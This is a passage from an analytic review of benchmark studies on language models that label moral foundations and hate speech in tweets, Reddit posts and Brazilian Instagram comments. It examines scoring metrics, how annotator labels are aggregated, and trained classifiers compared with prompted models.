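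The evidence for moral labels is thinner. Chochlakis and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, with similarities taken from earlier psychological research, but they had no practical outcome to check the moral labels against. That corpus also doesn't separate virtues from vices, so it can't show how much credit "care" should get when the annotator wrote "harm". Partial credit would also raise the score for guessing, so any comparison with hate speech would need a new chance level. Still, counting how often the models in MFTCXplain confused vice with virtue within a foundation would help show whether they misread the tweet or only the labelling convention.

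### The missing "care" option

A model that follows the English, Italian or Portuguese chain-of-thought prompt cannot answer "care", so its F1 for care is zero. Even with a perfect F1 on the other ten classes, its macro-F1 could not exceed 10/11, or about 0.91.

The real loss is probably small. A model that would otherwise have reached an F1 of 0.30 on "care" loses about 0.03 from its average. Leaving out "care" could even raise the score, because it pushes a model towards "harm" on tweets such as "No one should suffer just because they're different", which these annotators did label as harm. In the three languages without "care", switching from the zero-shot prompt to the chain-of-thought prompt changes the moral score by between −0.05 and +0.06, and the changes nearly cancel out. In Persian, where the list is complete, the two changes are −0.05 and +0.02. The error makes the chain-of-thought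 results less trustworthy, but it explains hardly any of the gap.

### The same gap without hate speech

If the form of the question lowers the score, the same drop should appear when both questions are about values. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used sentences from news articles and party manifestos that experts had labelled with 19 values, such as achievement or personal security. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which is separate from Moral Foundations Theory. The classifiers learned from 44,758 labelled sentences, an advantage the prompted models in MFTCXplain did not have.

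The best macro-F1 on the 19 values was about 0.34. In an earlier version of the paper, Yeste and Rosso also trained a classifier to detect whether a sentence expresses any value at all, and its F1 was about 0.74. The difference of 0.40 is almost exactly the average gap in MFTCXplain, even though both tasks are about values and neither involves hate speech.

A good deal of the gap comes from guessing, which scores much higher on the yes-or-no question of whether a sentence expresses any value. About 51% of the test sentences do, so always answering yes scores 0.67. Each individual value appears in only about 3% of sentences on average, so always answering yes for every value gets a macro-F1 of no more than 0.06. Measured from those baselines, the classifier for the 19 values did at least as well as the yes-or-no classifier, at roughly 0.29 against 0.20.

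The comparison is limited because these were trained classifiers working on edited prose, and they could assign several values to a sentence. Their results also show that a low macro-F1 can partly reflect how a system turns its estimates into labels. A classifier gives each label a probability, and the researcher sets the threshold above which the label is assigned. Yeste and Rosso raised their main system's macro-F1 from 0.284 to 0.335 by tuning that threshold, without changing the trained model. The tuned version assigned 28% too many values, because F1 ignores correct rejections and so rewards generous labelling of rare classes. Researchers have no threshold to tune when a prompted model returns only one word.

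### What a matched test would look like

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, warns that scientific claims can be poorly supported when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it stands for. It also offers a checklist for building new benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

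MFTCXplain's moral score depends on several abilities at once. To score well, a model has to notice what the writer cares about, know that these annotators use the label "harm" when a writer condemns suffering, and choose the same labels they did when several are reasonable. Only the first of these is close to what most people would call moral reasoning, and a model could sometimes manage even that by matching words such as "kill" or "fake" to a label. The hate-speech score also depends on guessing the annotators' definition, but with two possible answers there are fewer ways to go wrong.

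A matched test would keep the original tweets and ask both questions in the same form. For each moral label, the researcher would draw equal numbers of tweets with and without it, explain the annotators' convention, and ask a yes-or-no question such as "Does the writer condemn cheating?" The hate-speech question would include a definition and use an equally balanced set of tweets. Both would be scored by balanced accuracy, on which a coin toss and a constant answer each get 0.50. If the models then did about as well on cheating as on hate speech, the form of the original task would be the main cause of the gap. If they still did much worse, the cause would have to be the moral question itself or the quality of its labels.

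A reverse test would make hate speech harder to guess. The model would classify each tweet by the kind of group it attacks, choosing from ten kinds and "none", with some of them as rare as purity. If the hate-speech score then fell towards 0.30, that would be strong evidence that the number and frequency of the answers matter more than the subject.

Existing studies allow parts of this comparison. Some pose the moral question about Twitter and Reddit posts as yes-or-no, and a Persian benchmark reduces the moral labels to four. The MFTCXplain tweets include several hundred examples each of harm and cheating, enough for a balanced test of the common labels. Purity may be too rare for such a test. If it is as rare among the tweets as among the words, the whole dataset has about 30 examples across four languages, and a recall of 0.70 measured on 30 tweets has a margin of error of about ±0.16.

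## Brazilian Instagram comments: prompted models and trained classifiers

Trager and colleagues tested only prompted models, so their results can't show whether the moral labels are hard to learn or merely hard to guess from a prompt. HateBRMoralXplain, a Brazilian dataset published in July 2026 with *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, allows that comparison. It has 7,000 Instagram comments with both hate-speech and moral labels. Francielle Vargas and Jackson Trager, who also led the MFTCXplain study, worked on it with a partly new team. They kept the ten moral labels and most of the prompt's wording, and added classifiers trained on the comments.

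### What the labels mean here

The comments come from an older corpus, *HateBR* (Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), which collected them from 30 posts by six Brazilian politicians, three liberal and three conservative, in the second half of 2019. Three specialists judged a comment offensive if it had at least one expression with a pejorative connotation. The team then dropped surplus comments to leave 3,500 offensive and 3,500 non-offensive ones. The specialists separately marked the offensive comments that attacked a group. There were only 727, and 496 of them concerned party politics.

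HateBRMoralXplain uses the first of these labels as its hate speech label. Its 3,500 "hateful" comments include 2,773 that Vargas and colleagues had labelled as not hate speech, such as one that tells a politician to return public money and ends with "canalha", roughly "scoundrel". Models therefore only have to decide whether a comment insults anyone, which is probably easier than deciding whether it attacks a group. In the original experiments, simple word-based classifiers reached an F1 of 0.85 on detecting offensive comments and 0.78 on identifying group attacks among them.

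For the moral labels, two annotators, one liberal and one conservative, followed the MFTCXplain procedure of giving up to three ranked labels, each with a rationale. Their kappa was 0.81 for what appears to be the first label, 0.67 for the second and 0.61 for the third. These figures probably overstate agreement. The team used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for answers that are close together on an ordered scale, but moral labels have no order. The calculation also skips comments where one annotator gave no label at that rank, so it leaves out disagreement about whether a second or third value is present.

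A simpler and more informative measure is how often the annotators had no moral label in common, which happened on 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments (8.7%). They shared at least one label on the rest, which is reassuring, although two people who can each choose three labels will sometimes overlap by chance.

As in MFTCXplain, the hateful comments mostly have vice labels. The annotators agreed on 4,128 labels for these comments, including 1,287 for harm, 1,200 for cheating and 1,094 for degradation. The five virtues together account for 184 labels, seven of them for authority.

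The published examples show how particular the labelling can be. One comment reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting." The annotator put the celebration under authority and subversion, "disgusting" under purity and degradation, and "stupid" under care and harm, although most readers would connect harm with the deaths. In another comment, "bunch of criminals" falls under fairness and cheating. Someone who had studied many such examples could learn which kind of insult goes with which label, but nothing in the prompt indicates this.

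### Three kinds of system

The table shows each prompted model's best Portuguese score on each task, along with the scores of two classifiers trained on the dataset. One is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a comment but ignores their order. The other is BERTimbau, a small language model pretrained on a large amount of Brazilian Portuguese text, which the team then trained on 80% of the comments. The team tested both classifiers on another 10%, or 700 comments.

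| System | Hate speech, macro-F1 | Moral labels, macro-F1 | Moral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.897 | 0.369 | one of 11 options |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.901 | 0.383 | one of 11 options |
| Bag of words, trained | 0.816 | 0.198 | six labels |
| BERTimbau, trained | 0.903 | 0.757 | six labels |

The hate-speech column is a fair comparison because every system answers the same yes-or-no question. Counting words closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between random guessing and the best prompted model. Surface cues are therefore enough for most of the hate-speech score, as expected when the label depends on pejorative expressions. Scores also have little room to rise above 0.90, because the original annotators had an average kappa of 0.75, which on an evenly split set means two of them agreed on about 88% of comments.

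The moral column mixes two tasks. The prompted models had to choose one of the ten virtue and vice labels or "None", with the same scoring rule as in MFTCXplain. The trained classifiers used six labels, one for each of the five foundations, with virtue and vice merged, and one for nonmoral comments. A prompted model therefore gets no credit for answering "care" when the annotator chose "harm", a mistake the trained classifiers can't make. The prompted models' average also includes five virtue classes that are very rare, at least among hateful comments. A model that recognised every vice and every nonmoral comment but no virtues would have a macro-F1 of at most 6/11, or about 0.55.

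The scoring may differ too. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* describes the trained classifier as choosing the single most probable label, but reports its accuracy as the share of comments with the whole set of labels correct. The difference between 0.38 and 0.76 therefore does not directly measure what training adds.

In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) tested several systems on 5,040 of the Brazilian comments, with the virtue and vice labels merged for each of the five foundations. GPT-4o mini, using a published set of prompts called MoVa, had an F1 of 0.36, compared with about 0.28 for labelling every comment with all five foundations. Merging the labels was therefore not enough to bring this prompted model near BERTimbau's score.

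The study's own classifier, CHARM, was trained on moral labels from other collections, including the Portuguese tweets in MFTCXplain, but not on these comments. Its F1 here was 0.38, so it came no closer to BERTimbau than the prompted models did. BERTimbau's advantage seems to come mostly from training on thousands of comments from the same source, labelled by the same people.

Part of that advantage comes from fitting how readily these annotators use each label. AUC helps show this because it doesn't depend on a classifier's cutoff between yes and no. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen text with a label higher for that label than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the Brazilian comments, AUC was 0.82 for CHARM and 0.78 for the prompted GPT-4o mini, against 0.93 for BERTimbau on its six labels. By this measure, CHARM and GPT-4o mini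 are much closer to BERTimbau than their F1 scores suggest. They often score comments with a label above comments without it, but their cutoffs don't match how much evidence these annotators required to apply it.

Bag of words and BERTimbau used the same six labels and the same training comments, so their moral scores are easier to compare. Bag of words scored 0.20 and BERTimbau 0.76. Word counts work well for detecting insults but are apparently of little use for identifying which foundation is involved. Still, the bag-of-words AUC of 0.57 is suspiciously low. If "criminals" points to cheating and "disgusting" to degradation, a bag-of-words model should learn some of these associations.

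Other results also suggest that some of the training went badly. mBERT, a multilingual relative of BERTimbau, scored 0.50 on hate speech after training on the same comments, which is no better than chance and far below the bag-of-words model. The paper notes this poor result but doesn't explain it. A failed training run seems likely. The bag-of-words moral score is best read as a lower limit on what surface cues can achieve.

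### What helped the prompted models

The team varied the prompts in five ways: it added a definition of hate speech, added political background, asked the two questions together or separately, translated the comments into English, and removed the explanation of Moral Foundations Theory.

The definition was a short list of conditions, beginning with "any pejorative connotation". Adding it to the plain hate-speech prompt raised GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.864 to 0.893 and Llama's from 0.822 to 0.901. Even on the easier task, the models lost points because the plain prompt didn't explain what these annotators meant by the label. The team did not try adding similar guidance for the moral labels, such as whether these annotators often put "stupid" under harm or when they chose a vice over a virtue.

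Adding background on the Bolsonaro government mostly lowered the scores. GPT-4o mini's F1 on hate speech fell from 0.864 to 0.822, and both models scored lower on moral values when asked only about them. A paragraph about pension reform and deforestation may have been the wrong context for interpreting an insult.

Asking both questions in one prompt mainly improved moral classification. Llama's moral score rose from 0.270 to 0.370, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.351 to 0.369. This may be because the model had to write its hate-speech answer first and could use it when choosing a moral value. Since nearly every hateful comment has a moral label, usually a vice, a "yes" makes "None" and the virtues less likely. The hate-speech definition on its own also raised Llama's moral score, from 0.270 to 0.318, although it doesn't mention moral values.

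The moral question's effect on hate-speech detection is doubtful. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* reports that adding it improved detection by about 2 to 3%. But with the definition in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's score rose by only 0.004, and Llama's fell by 0.008. The largest gain, 0.071, came when GPT-4o mini's prompt also included the political background, which had itself lowered the model's score.

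The two tasks differed more clearly when the team put the comments through Google Translate and repeated all the prompts. Hate-speech scores fell in every condition, by 0.09 on average. Moral scores rose in five conditions and fell in seven, changing by less than 0.01 on average. The team suggests that translation loses some of the meaning and that moral values may not carry over between cultures. The second suggestion fits these results poorly, since the moral scores hardly changed. More likely, the translations softened or lost the particular insults that decide the hate-speech label but preserved the broad complaint. Still, the moral scores were low to begin with, so they had less room to fall.

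In the last experiment, the prompt still listed the ten moral labels but no longer explained them. The moral score fell by 34% for GPT-4o mini and 36% for Llama, while the hate-speech score rose by 2% for GPT-4o mini and fell by 6% for Llama. "Hate speech" is a common term that the models can apply in some form without help, while "subversion" and "degradation" have technical meanings in this theory. The shorter prompt also left out the instruction to give only the single most prominent value, so some of the loss may come from badly formatted answers. Even so, if five short descriptions can raise the moral score by about half, some of the remaining errors probably reflect incomplete knowledge of the labels.

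### Training a model to attend to the moral words

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* mainly proposes a training method called supervised moral rationale attention. Models such as BERTimbau represent a text by giving each word a weight, known as attention, that controls how much it contributes. The method trains the model to put that weight on the words the annotator marked as the reason for a moral label. If the classifier's difficulty was finding the morally relevant words, the method should help a good deal.

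The method adapts an earlier one by Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, which used the words annotators had marked as evidence of hate speech. Leaving out technical details, both methods minimise this quantity:

total loss = classification loss + α × (1/L) × Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

The classification loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels. L is the number of words, aᵢ is the share of attention on word i, and rᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked that word and 0 if not. α is the weight given to the second part. In the moral version, that part applies only to comments with a moral label and a marked rationale.

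In the seven-word comment "O povo ODEIA vcs, bando de marginais" ("The people HATE you, bunch of criminals"), the last three words are the rationale for the fairness label. If the model spreads its attention evenly, each word gets 1/7 and the alignment penalty is about 0.33. If it divides its attention equally among the three marked words, the penalty falls to 0.19. The penalty can't reach zero because the attention shares add up to one, while the three marks add up to three.

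BERTimbau's accuracy on hate speech rose from 0.9029 to 0.9114 with the method, or from 632 to 638 correct answers on 700 test comments. For moral labels, macro-F1 rose from 0.757 to 0.772, and the share of comments with exactly the right labels rose from 0.720 to 0.723, or about two comments. Differences this small could easily come from a different random split or training run. A second table in the same paper reverses the order of the hate-speech scores, listing 0.9114 for the earlier method and 0.9028 for the moral one.

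The effect may be small because of the attention weight, which the team reports as only 0.001. If this is α, the alignment penalty barely influenced training. But a stronger penalty might not have improved the labels either. Eilertsen and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100 on an English dataset of 20,148 posts. The overlap between the model's most-attended words and the human rationales, measured by a word-level F1, rose from 0.12 to 0.68, but the classification score barely changed.

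The moral method also improved the overlap with human rationales on hate speech, from 0.85 to 0.90 by word-level F1. On moral labels, the reported rise from 0.725 to 0.966 is harder to trust. A second measure, the share of comments in which the words marked by the model and the annotator overlap by more than half, stayed at 0.235. Under the paper's formulas, an average word-level F1 of 0.966 would require that share to be at least 0.89, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

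### Sarcasm and missing context

The team also picked out 235 offensive comments that contain sarcasm or irony or depend heavily on cultural knowledge. One reads "If you throw a work permit, there won't be one left", apparently a joke that the people it mocks would run from a job. It contains no insulting word but is labeled hate speech. Some harmless comments are also difficult to classify. "The people aren't stupid anymore" includes an insult but negates it, and "Chic, these kids of the 'Myth'" makes sense only to readers who know that "Myth" was a nickname for Bolsonaro.

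According to the team, Llama labelled such cases correctly when prompted for a moral value as well as a hate-speech answer, and incorrectly when prompted only for a hate-speech answer. Both prompts included the definition. This suggests that asking what a comment condemns or values can draw attention to an implied insult. But the team reports no score for the 235 comments, and Llama's overall score was slightly lower with the moral question (0.893 against 0.901), so any gain on the difficult comments must have come with losses on others.

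The 235 comments are also too few to affect the main result much. They make up 6.7% of the offensive comments, so a model could miss all of them, failing completely on implicit hate speech, and still get a high score by finding the other 93%.

### A hate-speech signal for moral prediction

If hateful comments nearly always have vice labels, an estimate of whether the text is hateful might help a classifier label moral values. Fu and Rizoiu built this idea into CHARM in September 2026. CHARM starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the prompted Llama. It first learns the five foundations from MFTCXplain and 30% of the training data in the English Twitter, Reddit and news corpora, then learns the ten virtue and vice labels from MFTCXplain alone.

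In the second stage, CHARM estimates the probability that a text is hate speech and uses it to adjust u, the list of numbers that represents the text:

u′ = u × (1 + γ) + β

γ and β are lists of numbers calculated from the hate-speech probability. They scale or shift each number in u before CHARM predicts the moral labels. CHARM also learns from the annotators' rationales. A third component uses a dictionary based on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours.

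Fu and Rizoiu removed each component in turn. The table shows what happened without the hate-speech signal.

| Test texts | F1, with / without | AUC, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| MFTCXplain, ten labels | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| MFTCXplain, five foundations | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Twitter corpus | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| News corpus | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
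| Debate arguments | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Everyday social norms | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Norms for chatbot replies | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

On MFTCXplain, the signal raised F1 slightly for the ten labels and not at all for the five foundations, as one would expect if hatefulness helps a model tell vice from virtue but not harm from cheating. On the Twitter and Reddit corpora, F1 rose substantially, but AUC stayed level or fell. The signal seems to have changed how readily CHARM assigned labels there without improving its ability to tell which texts they fit. The small AUC gains on the last four sets are better evidence that the signal helps than these large F1 gains.

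The other components mattered more in several tests. Removing the rationales lowered F1 on the ten MFTCXplain labels from 0.47 to 0.42. Removing the cooperation dictionary lowered F1 from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes.

CHARM also detects hate speech. On MFTCXplain, its macro-F1 was 0.70 for hate speech and 0.47 for the ten moral labels. This gap of 0.23 is smaller than the prompted models' average gap of about 0.41. AUC puts both tasks on a common scale, because guessing scores 0.5 on either. By AUC, CHARM did better on the moral labels (0.83) than on hate speech (0.79). Prompted GPT-4o mini also had a higher AUC for the five foundations (0.75) than for hate speech (0.61).

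The GPT-4o mini figures come from different prompts, and its hate-speech AUC may be lower because a model that answers only yes or no can't rank texts finely. CHARM's comparison is safer because one trained system produced both scores. AUC can be high for a rare label even when most of the texts given that label are misclassified, so 0.83 doesn't mean that CHARM's moral labels are reliable enough to use. But CHARM separates texts at least as well by moral label as by hatefulness, so language models can probably make the moral distinctions in these tweets.

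## Twitter and Reddit posts: one model, two opposite verdicts

Annotators often disagree about the moral labels for a text, so researchers have to combine their answers into one reference label before they can score a model. Much depends on how they do this, as two 2025 papers by Maciej Skórski and Alina Landowska show. Both test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the English Twitter and Reddit corpora. In July, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concluded that such models overlook much moral content and have "fundamental limitations" in moral reasoning. In August, *Beyond Human Judgment* concluded that the models find far more moral content than people do and usually rank in the top quarter of annotators.

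### July: a label counts if anyone chose it

The July study merged each virtue with its vice, so "care" and "harm" became one label. A foundation counted as present if at least one annotator had chosen it for that text. The study compared the prompted models with DeBERTa, a small Microsoft language model trained on four-fifths of a corpus and tested on the rest. DeBERTa was also trained on one whole corpus and tested on the other, which is closer to the situation of a prompted model that has never been trained on these annotators' labels.

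The table gives F1 scores, with Twitter first and Reddit second in each cell.

| Foundation | Claude, simple prompt | Claude, improved prompt | DeBERTa, same corpus | DeBERTa, other corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| Care | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Fairness | 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.56 |
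| Loyalty | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| Purity | 0.42 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.39 |
| Average of the five | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Any moral content | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.78 |

DeBERTa beat Claude on every foundation when its training and test texts came from the same corpus. It led Claude with the simple prompt by an average of 0.20 on Twitter and 0.13 on Reddit. When DeBERTa was trained on the other corpus, the lead shrank to 0.06 and 0.03, and Claude scored higher on fairness in the tweets and loyalty in the Reddit comments. Most of DeBERTa's advantage therefore came from training on the same corpus it was tested on, as with the classifier trained on Brazilian comments.

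Even DeBERTa's remaining lead may be overstated. Its reported error rates and F1 scores come from different cutoffs between yes and no. On authority in the tweets, for example, it misses 17% of cases at the cutoff used for the error rates and 26% at the one used for the F1 scores. If the F1 cutoff was chosen because it worked best on the test texts, the F1 scores give DeBERTa an unfair advantage, since Claude had no cutoff to adjust.

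The improved prompt included an instruction to look harder for moral content and a reminder that a text can have several labels. It raised scores for some models and foundations and lowered them for others. Claude's F1 for purity in the tweets rose from 0.42 to 0.50, while its F1 for loyalty on Reddit fell from 0.40 to 0.36. The improved prompt mostly made Claude assign labels more often. In the tweets, Claude missed 65% of the purity cases with the simple prompt and 42% with the improved one, but the share of tweets without purity that it wrongly labeled as purity rose from 9.5% to 22%.

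The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o mini, probably the OpenAI model in Trager and colleagues' study, averaged 0.35 across the five foundations in the tweets, while Claude averaged 0.53. On loyalty, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy was 0.51, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Some of the low moral scores in MFTCXplain may therefore reflect the choice of a small model.

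### What a single annotator would have missed

The 65% miss rate is measured against a standard that no single reader is likely to meet. Each tweet had three to eight annotators, and the any-annotator rule counts everything that any of them noticed. A fair benchmark is the share of that total that a typical annotator found.

The July paper doesn't give this figure, but two sets of published numbers allow an estimate. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, counted how often the Twitter annotators chose each foundation. Purity, in either its virtue or its vice form, appears in 9.3% of their 128,418 individual annotations. The share of tweets that count as purity under the July rule follows from Claude's results, because precision, hit rate and false-alarm rate together determine how common a label is:

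odds of the label = precision / (1 − precision) × false-alarm rate / hit rate

For purity, the odds are 0.517 / 0.483 × 0.095 / 0.354 = 0.29, or about 22% of tweets. If annotators mark purity 9.3% of the time and 22% of tweets count as purity, a typical annotator marks it on about 42% of those tweets and misses the other 58%. The table repeats the calculation for each foundation.

| Foundation | Share of annotations | Share of tweets, any-annotator rule | Typical annotator misses | Claude misses, simple prompt |
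|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 14% | 32% | 55% | 58% |
| Care | 20% | 41% | 51% | 25% |
| Fairness | 19% | 36% | 46% | 32% |
| Loyalty | 14% | 30% | 55% | 68% |
| Purity | 9% | 22% | 58% | 65% |

Claude missed far fewer cases of care and fairness than a typical annotator, about as many of authority, and more of loyalty and purity. The estimates are rough because the two papers used slightly different versions of the corpus. The comparison also favours people on false alarms. Under this rule, any "yes" from an annotator makes the label correct, so annotators can't raise false alarms, but Claude did.

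Skórski and Landowska also report that the models assign fewer foundations per text than the reference labels contain, which they treat as a sign that the models lack a nuanced understanding of morality. With the simple prompt, Claude assigned about 1.4 foundations per tweet, compared with 1.6 in the pooled labels and fewer than 0.8 from a typical annotator. Claude therefore assigned more foundations than most of the annotators did individually, though fewer than all of them combined.

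Many of the pooled labels rest on one person's opinion. Tweets had about 3.7 annotations each, which works out to 0.34 purity marks per tweet. Tweets labeled as purity averaged only 1.5 such marks, so about half of them, or more, must have been marked by a single annotator. On those tweets, a model that gave the same answer as the other annotators was marked wrong.

### Estimating a label from the annotators' reliability

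The August study replaced the any-annotator rule with a version of the Dawid-Skene method, named after the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The method treats the true label as unknown and estimates it from the annotators' answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. In the notation of Skorski and Landowska, the probability that text i truly belongs to category k is

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … 

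Here πₖ is how common category k is. Each θ is the probability that one annotator would give the answer they actually gave if k were the true category. The ∝ sign means the results for all categories still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose that three annotators judge whether tweets express purity, and that 10% of tweets do. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Annotator | Says "purity" when it is present | Says "purity" when it is absent |
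|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| B, cautious | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| C, liberal with the label | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Only A marks the first tweet as expressing purity. If purity is present, the probability of this pattern is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.0160, where 0.50 and 0.40 are the chances that B and C miss it. If purity is absent, the probability is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.0120. The probability that the tweet expresses purity is therefore 0.0160 / (0.0160 + 0.0120), or 0.57. The same calculation for other patterns shows how the three ways of making a reference label differ.

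| Who says "purity" | Any-annotator rule | Majority rule | Dawid-Skene probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | no | 0.57 |
| C only | yes | no | 0.02 |
| A and B | yes | yes | 0.96 |
| B and C | yes | yes | 0.31 |

A's vote outweighs B's and C's combined because C marks purity so often that C's purity votes carry little information.

In practice nobody knows the annotators' reliability in advance, so the method has to estimate both reliability and the labels. The classic procedure starts with a guess at each label, such as the share of annotators who chose it, and uses those guesses to estimate each annotator's reliability. It then recalculates the labels as above and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If the four tweets in the table were the whole dataset, their probabilities would add up to 1.86 cases of purity. A marked two tweets whose probabilities add up to 1.53,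 so A's new hit rate would be 1.53/1.86, or 0.82. C marked two whose probabilities add up to only 0.33, so C's hit rate would drop from 0.60 to 0.18, and C's "yes" would count for even less in the next round.

Skorski and Landowska fitted all these quantities at once with an optimisation program. They started from a weak assumption that each annotator is right about 80% of the time, which a few dozen answers easily override. Without some such assumption, swapping "yes" and "no" and assuming that everyone is usually wrong would fit the data equally well.

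### August: Claude among the annotators

Measured against the estimated labels, Claude missed 7.8% of the purity cases in the tweets and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the other tweets. The average annotator missed 59% and wrongly flagged 7%. Across the three models, three corpora and five foundations, the models missed 19% of cases and had a false-alarm rate of 16%, while people missed 53% and had a false-alarm rate of 10%.

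The study ranked Claude and the annotators by balanced accuracy. On the Twitter corpus, which had 23 annotators, Claude's percentiles correspond to first place out of 24 on purity, fifth on authority, sixth on loyalty, seventh on care and eighth on fairness. On Reddit, which had only six annotators, Claude came first on three foundations and second on the other two.

Claude was average at the broader task of judging whether a text has any moral content. It came 13th of 24 on Twitter and fourth of seven on Reddit, with balanced accuracies of 75% and 74%. On Reddit, the other two models in the study, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, did worse at this than all six annotators.

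In the third corpus, of news texts, Claude missed 45% of the loyalty cases and 36% of the purity cases, yet it ranked above at least three-quarters of the crowd workers on both foundations. A high rank did not require high accuracy, because the workers' average balanced accuracy was only 62% to 64% on the five foundations.

An independent expert reviewed a sample of posts where a model had found much more moral content than the annotators, to check whether the annotators had missed it. The expert agreed with the model in the "vast majority" of cases. One post asks whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". None of its annotators marked any moral content, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Claude's answer seems defensible, at least for authority.

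Another example is less convincing. A commenter objects to victim blaming and criticises a therapist for sharing confidential information with a friend. Claude marked all five foundations, including purity, on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred. The paper doesn't report how many posts the expert read or whether the expert knew which labels came from the model. The sample also left out posts where people had found more than the model, so it couldn't show what the model misses.

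### What caused the reversal

The two studies differ in their labels, prompts and scores, and in what they compare Claude with. The difference in scores is the easiest to check, because the July error rates can be converted into balanced accuracy.

| Balanced accuracy of Claude | July, simple prompt | July, improved prompt | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, Twitter | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Average of five foundations, Twitter | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
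| Average of five foundations, Reddit | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Any moral content, Twitter | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Any moral content, Reddit | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement on individual foundations remains when both studies use the same metric, so it didn't come from the switch from F1 to balanced accuracy.

The prompt had some effect. The August prompt listed the five foundations and asked for true or false on each, without urging the model to find more. Even so, Claude marked at least some foundations more often than it had with July's simple prompt. It marked loyalty on about 14% of the Reddit comments in July and on at least 19.5% in August. The August figure is a minimum, inferred from the fact that the overall share of "yes" answers must lie between the false-alarm rate and the hit rate.

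Answering yes more often can't explain the rest. In July, the improved prompt cut Claude's misses on purity by 23 percentage points but more than doubled its false alarms. Between July's simple prompt and the August study, its misses fell by 57 points while false alarms rose by less than three. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference in the August study. A short, plain prompt is unlikely to have made the same model so much better at recognising purity, which leaves the labels as the main cause.

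New labels don't always raise a score. Claude's balanced accuracy on "any moral content" with the simple prompt was almost the same in both studies. The reversal came from its scores on individual foundations. In July the broad question was easier for Claude than the average foundation, and in August it was harder. A study can therefore find that naming the moral value is harder or easier than detecting moral content, depending on how it combines the annotators' answers.

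The August labels also have a weakness, because Skorski and Landowska added each tested model to the pool as one more annotator. Claude's answers therefore helped decide the labels used to score Claude. In the invented example, suppose a model joins the three annotators with a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12, close to Claude's figures for purity. When only A has marked a tweet, a "yes" from the model raises the probability of purity from 0.57 to 0.91 and a "no" lowers it to 0.11, so the model is scored as correct either way.

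Human annotators benefit from the same circularity, but the model may benefit more because it labelled every text. Ren and colleagues calculate that the average Twitter annotator labelled about a seventh of the corpus. They also found clusters of annotators who had few or no tweets in common. The method can't easily compare the reliability of people in separate clusters except through the model's labels, since the model is the only annotator present in every cluster. Estimating the labels from the human answers alone and then scoring Claude against them would show how much this matters.

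The method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If several annotators on the same team share a habit, such as ignoring purity unless a tweet mentions religion, the method can overestimate their reliability because they agree with each other.

Finally, the two verdicts can both be true because the studies compared Claude with different baselines. In the July study, Claude did worse than a classifier trained on thousands of these annotators' labels, while in the August study it did better than the average individual annotator. Neither study measured the trained classifier, the prompted models and the annotators on one scale. DeBERTa, the trained classifier, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.81 on the five foundations in the tweets against the July labels, but its score against the August labels is unknown.

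### Two scores that mislead

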